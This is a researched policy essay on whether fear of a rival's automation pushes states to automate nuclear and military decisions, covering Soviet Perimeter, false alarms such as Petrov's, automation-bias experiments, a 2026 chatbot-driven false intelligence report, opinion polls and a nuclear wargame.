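While engineers worked on Perimeter, Soviet intelligence was trying to predict a nuclear attack. In 1981 the KGB and military intelligence began Project RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices or unusual blood drives. In Moscow, a computer model used about 40,000 weighted items to compare Soviet power with that of the United States, which was always scored at 100. Soviet experts considered 60 safe for their own country and anything below 40 critical, according to a secret review that American intelligence advisers completed in 1990. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

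RYaN was a decision-support system, with no authority to launch anything. A low score meant only that the Soviet Union was weak. To treat it as a warning, officials had to assume that the United States would attack once it was strong enough, so their use of the model depended on their existing fear of American intentions. The reports from abroad had a similar flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues passed on alarming information they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for it.

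In November 1983 NATO staffs practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The exercise would have looked like preparation for a nuclear attack to anyone watching for one, and Soviet planners had long worried that an exercise could hide a real attack. Viktor Esin, a general in the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that his service secretly raised its readiness on the general staff's orders when the exercise began.

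Historians disagree about how frightened the leaders were. Raising readiness during a rival's exercise can be an ordinary precaution, and the secrecy reduced the chance that NATO would notice and react. Still, Kataev recalled that his department considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Soviet officials feared that American leaders would choose to attack, but they don't seem to have worried that American computers would make that decision.

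### Did either side copy the other?

A remark by Korobushin comes closest to suggesting that the Soviets copied an American system. When Hines and colleagues asked him why the Soviets had expected an attack, he mentioned American flying command posts that "used the recorded voice of the president to activate launch commands". He said that in 1977 "we developed a similar but better system".

If Korobushin thought a recording could launch missiles after the president's death, he believed the United States had something like a dead hand, and the Soviet Union then built one. Those would be the first and third links of the claim about automation. But he cited the aircraft as one of several signs that the Americans were preparing to strike, along with more missiles and warheads. A flying command post also has officers on board, and a Soviet system for sending orders didn't by itself take the decision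 away from people. His remark is weak evidence because it is a single ambiguous sentence from 15 years after the event.

The two solutions also differed greatly. Blair described the American one as having "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". If Soviet planners had wanted to match it, they would have given their marshals more authority. Instead, they kept the codes at the centre and built machinery to send them. The two governments seem to have responded to the same danger separately, each in a way that suited how far it trusted its own officers.

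There is even less evidence that American officials wanted a dead hand because Moscow had one. Eisenhower's authorisation came almost three decades before Perimeter went on duty. The United States had the parts for a similar system, including its own command rockets and a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. It never combined them because it feared an accident, according to a *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson quoted in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Lovegood, 2009).

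Many American officials may not have known about Perimeter, in which case fear of it couldn't have pushed them to automate in return. Former senior officials from the State Department and the White House, quoted in *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009), told Thompson they had never heard of it. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, say instead that Washington did find out, and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it wouldn't target Soviet leaders directly. If so, the United States responded to a rival's dead hand by offering reassurance.

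### A deterrent nobody had heard of

Perimeter could have been a very good deterrent, but only if American planners knew about it. Suppose they thought a surprise attack on Moscow had a 50% chance of preventing retaliation, and Perimeter cut this to 5%. Planners who did not know about Perimeter would still assume 50%, so the system would do nothing to deter them, even though it made retaliation much more likely.

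The Americans had a milder form of the same problem. They kept Eisenhower's instructions so secret that their existence became public only in the early 1980s. The problem was milder because a Soviet planner could reasonably guess that some American general had authority to retaliate, whereas nobody would guess that the Soviets had a fleet of radio rockets. One head of Strategic Air Command also told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

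Thompson asked his sources why the Soviets had kept the system secret. They had done so partly out of habit and partly for fear that the Americans would find a way to disable it. But The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes him as saying that the more interesting reason was that the Soviets had built it "to deter themselves". Yarynich was one of the sources who told him this. Another, Zheleznyakov, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

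A Soviet leader might receive a warning that he thought had a 20% chance of being real. Without Perimeter, his generals would press him to launch immediately, because if he waited and the attack was real, he might die before he could order retaliation. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because the Soviet Union would still strike back if the attack was real and nothing would happen if the alarm was false. This would work even if no American knew about the system, so unlike deterrence, it is compatible with the secrecy.

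Perimeter would have removed only some of the pressure, though, because it protected the launch order but not the missiles. A general who expected to lose his silos still had a reason to fire early, and the Soviets kept preparing to do so. Korobushin said that some missiles could be ready in 60 seconds and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

Switching Perimeter on would also have added a danger, since its crew or sensors might have mistaken an accident combined with a communications failure for an attack. RAND treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could start. Whether Perimeter made the world safer depends on whether this danger outweighed the benefit of giving leaders a reason to wait, and there is no publicly known crisis in which a Soviet leader waited because of it.

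### An American dead hand?

In August 2019 Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed that the United States might need its own automated system based on AI. The president would choose in advance how to respond to different attacks. Software would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the launch.

Lowther and McGiffin make their proposal because new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles, could leave a president six minutes at most to respond. Like the American and Soviet planners before them, they fear a strike too fast for the leadership to answer. They mention Perimeter as a precedent and complain that Russia and China don't share America's moral dilemmas, but their argument would be just as strong if the Soviet Union had never built Perimeter.

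The proposed American system would delegate more than Perimeter did. By most accounts, Perimeter could launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so it might respond to a false radar track that could not have triggered Perimeter.

The reaction was mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, was keen to use AI almost everywhere but rejected this proposal, saying nuclear command was the one area that gave him pause. Lowther and McGiffin conceded a technical difficulty, which is that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repetition as it can learn the board game Go.

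A missile that arrives in six minutes might kill the president, but it wouldn't destroy the submarines at sea. Someone else would then have to give them orders, and Eisenhower's instructions had dealt with that by naming a person to do it. Pre-delegation has serious dangers of its own, but a general who takes over after Washington is destroyed can at least wait until a weapon has exploded before ordering a launch.

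Lowther and McGiffin also discussed alternatives to automation, including mobile missiles that would survive a first strike, attacking first on clear intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close enough to Russia and China to leave their leaders equally short of time. They hoped this last option would push both countries towards arms control, as they believe similar missiles did in the 1980s. Esin, however, said that if American missiles returned to Europe, Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of striking first. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates the Interfax report of his remarks. According to the same report, Russia had modernised Perimeter.

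## What do Petrov and other false alarms show about human judgment?

Opponents of automated retaliation often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to believe a computer's report of an American attack in 1983. He made a good decision, but he had far less power over Soviet missiles than the popular story suggests, and he knew things about the computer that most officers would not have known.

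### Five missiles

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite watching the American missile fields reported a launch, then four more. Soviet leaders already feared an American attack, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

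The satellite had detected sunlight. Its designers had chosen an orbit from which it saw the missile fields at a slant, so that a rising missile's hot exhaust would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the satellite and one of the fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software classified the flashes as missiles.

Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the alarm. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs. He knew the system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He had also learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so the five reported seemed far too few.

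The ground radars showed nothing unusual either, but as Physics Today points out, they would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellites did. The lack of radar detections was therefore very weak evidence of a false alarm at first, and became stronger as time passed. Petrov had to judge whether the alarm was real before that evidence was complete, and he later said he had never been certain.

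When Petrov's computer raised the alarm, it automatically sent it up the chain of command, and Petrov called the next command centre to say it was false. At least three more groups of officers would have assessed the alarm before anyone acted on it: the command of the early-warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the general staff. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats a common but incorrect version of the story, in which Petrov decided not to alert his superiors.

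Even if everyone had believed the alarm, the general staff would probably have gone no further than a preliminary command, which made the missiles ready to receive a launch order. Soviet plans at the time seem to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch, and there would have been none because the alarm was false. Specialists disagree about how soon that requirement changed.

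Petrov's decision still mattered. If he had confirmed the alarm, frightened leaders would have had an expert's judgment as well as a satellite's signal, and nobody can be sure what they would have done. Contradicting the system took some courage, because its designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person. He was able to do it because he knew how the software could fail and had his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer who knew only how to read the screen would have had much less basis for judging whether the alarm was real.

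### A test program, a chip and a research rocket

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because software that simulated one had got into the live warning computer. The accident is usually known as the training-tape error. About ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert after about six minutes.

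Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The letter is a clear example of one government worrying about mistakes in its rival's machines. He complained about the error, but his letter is not evidence that he wanted to give Soviet machines more authority.

The American system failed again the following summer. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning sensors, constantly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines were working. Each message had a space for the number of incoming missiles. A faulty chip that cost 47 cents put the digit 2 into that space at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the early morning of 3 June from declassified documents, which differ on some details:

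| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Screens at Strategic Air Command show 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber crews receive orders to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The crews shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft |
| 2:31 | The screens show 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | Pentagon screens show 200 submarine missiles |
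| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the conference to a more serious level |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally says there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point, a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The officers could see data from some of the satellites and radars directly, and it showed no attack. By 2:49 everyone was reportedly convinced that the numbers were wrong, yet the duty officer then raised the conference to the level that could involve the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated, were told that this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Raising the conference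 level also started a procedure that put an aircraft in the air.

Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false numbers appeared again. Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to start their engines, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other centres had ended their conference. People stopped both alarms, and the president never had to make a decision. But they were following checklists written for a surprise attack, and none of the checklists included a step for an officer who thought the screen was broken.

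The alarm of 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

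The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radar crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, because the warning system activates the briefcase routinely, well before anyone has decided that an attack is under way. The radar worked properly, but the crews didn't have Norway's written notice of the launch, and a faster or more accurate sensor wouldn't have supplied it.

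### The alarms that become famous

In all four cases, people recognised the alarm as false, but four cases are too few to show that people are good at this. If officers had failed half the time, they would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. The cases may also be a biased sample, because if a failure had led to nuclear war, historians might not have survived to record it.

Data exist on many more alarms, but they mostly concern easy cases. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about signals that might have been missiles, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be possible threats to North America. NORAD estimated that faulty computers also produced false messages about two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these before June 1980. Less is known about Soviet alarms, though the Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape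 accident of its own in the 1970s.

The record also shows only whether people mistake a false alarm for an attack, not whether they would dismiss a real warning. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. In December 1941, an American officer did dismiss a real warning. Two radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor and reported a large group of aircraft. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry.

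People have also mistakenly believed they were under attack. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighters returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles. It shot one down, though the crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other, Task & Purpose reports. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that helps ships track friendly aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. Investigators partly blamed the "expectation and false belief" that this link and the system for identifying friendly planes were working. The Gettysburg's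 crew erred by trusting their equipment too much, and the Vincennes's crew by trusting theirs too little. Humans made the decision in both cases, so a rule requiring a human to decide would not have prevented either mistake.

### How fear makes an alarm more convincing

How much an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose, as an illustration, that a warning system makes one check a day. It detects 99% of real attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is *p*, the chance that an alarm is real is

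0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

In the first row, a billion days would include 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Almost every alarm would be false, even though the system is very accurate, because attacks are so rare. In the last row, attacks are a thousand times as common, and real alarms outnumber false ones by about ten to one.

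The sensors are the same in every row, so a government that becomes more afraid should find the same alarm more convincing. This is reasonable if the fear is justified, but otherwise the government will be confident in a false alarm for what seem to be good reasons.

A country may fear that its rival's weapons will launch by mistake, as well as that the rival will choose to attack. Suppose A puts the chance of a deliberate attack by B at 1 in a million per day, and an alarm has a 1% chance of being real. A then hears that B has let software control some of its missiles, and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per day that the software will launch them by mistake. A now puts the total chance of a launch at 11 in a million per day, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 10%. This happens although A doesn't think B has become more hostile, and B may not have automated anything.

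A belief of this kind would also have weakened Petrov's best argument, which was that five missiles were too few for a planned American attack. A malfunctioning computer could plausibly launch only five, so an officer who worried more about a rival's automation would be less reassured by a small attack.

A leader could believe an alarm and still have no reason to launch. Five missiles fired by mistake could kill millions, but they couldn't destroy a large nuclear arsenal, so a leader who suspected an accident could wait and still be able to retaliate. The danger is greatest if the leader thinks the first few missiles are meant to cut off communications before a larger attack, as Russian officers could have thought in 1995.

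Independent evidence helps, but it reassures less when fear is already high. Suppose a radar would miss a real attack 5% of the time and always shows nothing when the satellite's alarm is false. If the radar shows nothing, a 1% chance that the alarm is real falls to about 0.05%, but a 91% chance falls only to about 33%. This evidence is useful only once the radar has had time to detect any missiles, and at first Petrov's radars had not.

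The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that false alarms become more common in a crisis, when rivals move more forces and hold more exercises. In that case, an officer who used the peacetime rate would trust the alarm too much. No officer works through a formula in ten minutes, but the June 1980 checklists, which assumed that a Soviet attack could come at any moment, had much the same effect as a high value of *p*.

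### When people believe the machine

In June 1980, the officers kept responding to the numbers on their screens although the sensors showed nothing, which looks like an early example of automation bias. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people follow a machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion.

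Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003, partly because of automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to errors in automated tracking and identification combined with an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to an online experiment, and 236 completed it. The cadets used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to identify whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the picture were obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft.

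In most rounds, the cadets then received advice and were told that it came from an AI or a human analyst. They were also told whether this adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022 in Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

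These results are from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, out of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores. They are more useful for judging human oversight, which matters only when the machine is wrong. In these figures, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, but a wrong recommendation still changed their answer about one time in 12.

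The cadets treated advice from people and machines almost alike, changing their answers in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human. Testing mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when it hadn't. That is sensible, but it makes a cadet's judgment depend on whether the people who describe a system's testing are telling the truth.

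Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference from the public, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should account for some of this, but five practice questions are a rough measure of skill.

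According to Kahn and colleagues, both groups showed much more algorithm aversion (about 44% for cadets and 45% for the public) than automation bias. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

The experiment probably makes oversight look easier than it is in practice. Its AI was wrong about half the time, and a military would be unlikely to use such a system. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and is therefore badly prepared for a mistake. The cadets also had only a tiny amount of course credit at stake, and the experiment couldn't measure errors of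 omission.

Knowing a little about AI may even make people more likely to trust it too much. In the nine-country study, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives all its officers a short introduction to AI could leave many of them in the group that relies on it too much.

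Evidence from actual wars is harder to assess. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, Israel's software for finding suspected militants, even though it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that soldiers had only seconds to check each target were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders chose to require. If so, the commanders made the important human judgment when they set that level, before soldiers checked any targets.

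### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had helped to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

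According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the military's usual report format, which made it look like ordinary intelligence.

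Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was actually carrying. According to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, CNN also couldn't find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The claim about a war is one person's opinion. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. That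 is much less severe than a war.

No machine had authority to act in this case. The chatbot supported decisions, and a human was in the loop at every step. An analyst accepted its answer, commanders acted on the report, and other officials stopped the operation. The case is good evidence that human approval can fail to catch an AI's mistake for quite a long time. It is also evidence that people can eventually catch one if they go back to the original material and have time. Officials had time here because aircraft on their way to a ship can turn around, unlike a missile.

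The mistake might also have happened without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thought AI made it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. To find out whether AI makes such errors more common, we would need to know how often analysts write false reports with and without it. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources knew of earlier comparable errors but gave no rate.

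The same difficulty arises with the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war. Many critics blamed AI, but former military officials and others familiar with the bombing told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that people were responsible. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the American targeting system. Both could be right, since people are supposed to keep the data up to date, and software that helps them strike 1,000 targets in a day gives them less chance to notice when it is outdated.

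There is also no sign that the Americans were responding to Chinese automation. They thought the ship was helping to build a nuclear weapon, so their fear was about intentions and capabilities. Such a shipment probably seemed fairly plausible in the middle of a war with Iran, so they needed less evidence to believe the false report.

The case could, however, affect what Chinese officials believe about American machines. They now have a published example of American forces nearly boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot, which gives them reason to expect more mistakes. The early public reaction in China was restrained. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned about putting speed before verification.

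## What do surveys and wargames find about matching a rival?

Historical cases rarely isolate the fear of a rival's automation, because a government that worries about a rival's machines usually worries about its missiles and intentions too. In surveys and wargames, researchers can vary one of these factors and hold the others constant. They have found that Americans are more willing to build AI weapons if a rival builds them first, and that some wargame players loosen control of nuclear weapons when they fear losing contact with those weapons. But researchers do not seem to have published an experiment on the central step in the claim, in which one state lets a machine make a decision because it believes its rival has already done so.

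### Support for AI weapons when a rival goes first

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. More of them opposed than supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that the balance reversed when respondents considered other nations developing the weapons first. A 2018 Brookings survey of 2,000 adult internet users found a similar reversal on AI technologies for warfare.

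| | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, plain question | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| 2025, if other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2018, plain question | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| 2018, if adversaries are already developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The share without an opinion hardly changed in either poll, so most of the extra support seems to have come from people who would otherwise have opposed the weapons. In 2025 the share who strongly supported building them rose from 12% to 25%. Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general, although Axios named China in its headline.

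Neither poll seems to have split people into random groups. In Brookings's published questionnaire, the plain question comes immediately before the one about adversaries, and Gallup's account doesn't mention separate groups. People who have just answered the plain question might take the next one as a hint that adversaries ought to matter, or they might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz, who also questioned the same people twice in their study of Russian nuclear threats, cite research that found both problems to be small. The rise of 14 or 15 points is therefore probably real, though random groups would have given a more reliable estimate of its size.

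A more serious problem is that the second question adds a reason to build the weapons but none against. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to an earlier experiment on similar grounds in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Michael Horowitz had asked some Americans to assume that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. Carpenter pointed out that nobody had to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he was testing whether context changes opinions, and that varying one piece of wording at a time shows its effect. He strongly suspected that opposition would grow if the weapons sounded worse than the alternatives.

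The polls show that the argument about a rival is persuasive when nobody answers it. In a real debate, someone might reply that the rival's weapons had been firing on its own troops, which would weaken the case for matching them. Robert Work's question was about such a rival, whose machines were faster but worse. Horowitz told a lecture audience that moral qualms go away when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. But almost a third of Gallup's sample still opposed the weapons.

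### Building a weapon and letting it decide

A government could build an autonomous weapon and still require a person to approve every attack. The Gallup and Brookings questions are about developing these weapons, so they don't test whether people would drop that requirement.

Other polls suggest that many Americans see a large difference between developing AI weapons and deploying them. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) questioned 1,976 adults in February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's technology. Of these, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. Only 21% supported both developing and deploying them, and 79% said a human should always make the final decision before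 any use of lethal force.

These figures don't show that the public would keep the same views if a rival automated. The question about research mentioned enemies, but those about deployment and the final decision apparently didn't. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted in March, 73% of 2,200 American adults supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, and 13% opposed it. None of the poll's ten questions mentioned what another country was doing. ARI, which campaigns for human control, also didn't give people any military reason to do without it. Support might have fallen a great deal or hardly at all if people had heard that a rival's drones attacked without waiting for approval.

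*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found this reluctance outside the United States too. In January 2026, the researchers surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about six military uses of AI, half of them lethal, with varying amounts of human control. In all nine countries, people were least supportive of lethal force with no human control.

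Jungherr and colleagues also looked at who supported military AI in general. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some of them may think their country needs military AI because it is dangerous. This would fit a spiral well, but the finding has other possible explanations, and the survey didn't vary what a rival was doing.

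Europeans who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. This looks like a fear of Russian intentions, which someone could have even if they believed that Russian officers approve every strike. The finding is also only a correlation, so people who distrust Russia may differ from other Europeans in some other way that explains their support.

Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which participants considered using autonomous weapons against either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the enemy's identity made no significant difference to support. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced participants similarly in all four countries, although Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

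This experiment doesn't test the fear of a rival's automation either, because an aggressive state may have no autonomous weapons and a terrorist group may have some. Its evidence about errors may be more useful. A government that believes its rival's machines often hit the wrong targets would have learned something about the risks of its own machines, which might make it less willing to copy the rival.

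### Reactions to a machine that threatens or kills

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the study closest to the missing experiment. They compared a nuclear threat that Putin controlled with one that a computer would carry out, and asked their British participants how Britain should respond.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat increased support for much higher military spending, reduced support for nuclear disarmament, and made Russia seem more threatening, compared with a vague warning. They had predicted that all three measures would also change when the threat came from a computer instead of Putin. None changed significantly, even though people found the computer's threat more believable.

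This is evidence against a simple version of the spiral, in which any delegation by B frightens A into arming. It isn't strong evidence, because people already felt very threatened once Putin had mentioned nuclear weapons, so the computer could add little to their fear. Military spending is also a poor measure of automation, and nobody in the study was asked whether a computer should control British missiles.

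The automated threat did make members of Parliament more cautious. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it than defying the threat that Putin controlled. A rival that automates its threats may therefore persuade a government to back down in a crisis, whether or not that government later automates anything itself.

Experts may react to a rival's automation with anger as well. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports an experiment in which American national security experts considered an accident where a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it. A rival's automation could therefore make war more likely without leading the other country to automate, since that country could retaliate with piloted aircraft.

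Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Experts this wary of AI might resist handing decisions to it, whatever a rival did. But they can be wary only if they know AI was involved, which wasn't obvious from the report about the Chinese ship.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

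Unlike a survey, the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) had people argue with teammates and draw up a plan. The 580 players, in 115 teams, ranged from students to a former head of state, and 71% were American. They played at universities, military colleges and an American nuclear weapons laboratory, among other places.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Most teams played both crises, which took about three hours. After each crisis, the team wrote a plan and its members filled in individual surveys.

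The researchers randomly varied who could hack whose nuclear command, control and communications. A successful hack would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They made the hack more powerful than a real one was likely to be, because if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

| Who could hack whom | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
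|---|---|---|
| Our State could hack Other State | 41% | 21% |
| Each could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| Other State could hack Our State | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that were only vulnerable to losing control of their nuclear weapons used them early, though one might expect that risk to encourage early use. In the second crisis, these teams were the least likely to go on alert. Among their players, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted the weapons would work. One player explained that the team "didn't think we'd be able to" use them.

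The ability to hack Other State was more dangerous. In the second crisis, 82% of teams that had this ability and couldn't be hacked themselves used it, often alongside plans to destroy Other State's nuclear weapons by other means. When each side could hack the other, 92% of teams used it. About 30% of teams without the ability included hacking in their plans anyway. The figures for nuclear use are less certain because each group had only about 30 teams or fewer, so 21% of a group is five or six teams.

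Some of the vulnerable teams also planned to loosen control of their own weapons. One gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful hack, and intended to tell Other State about it. Another planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". A third wanted to bring its command system "to an autonomous level". A fourth would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

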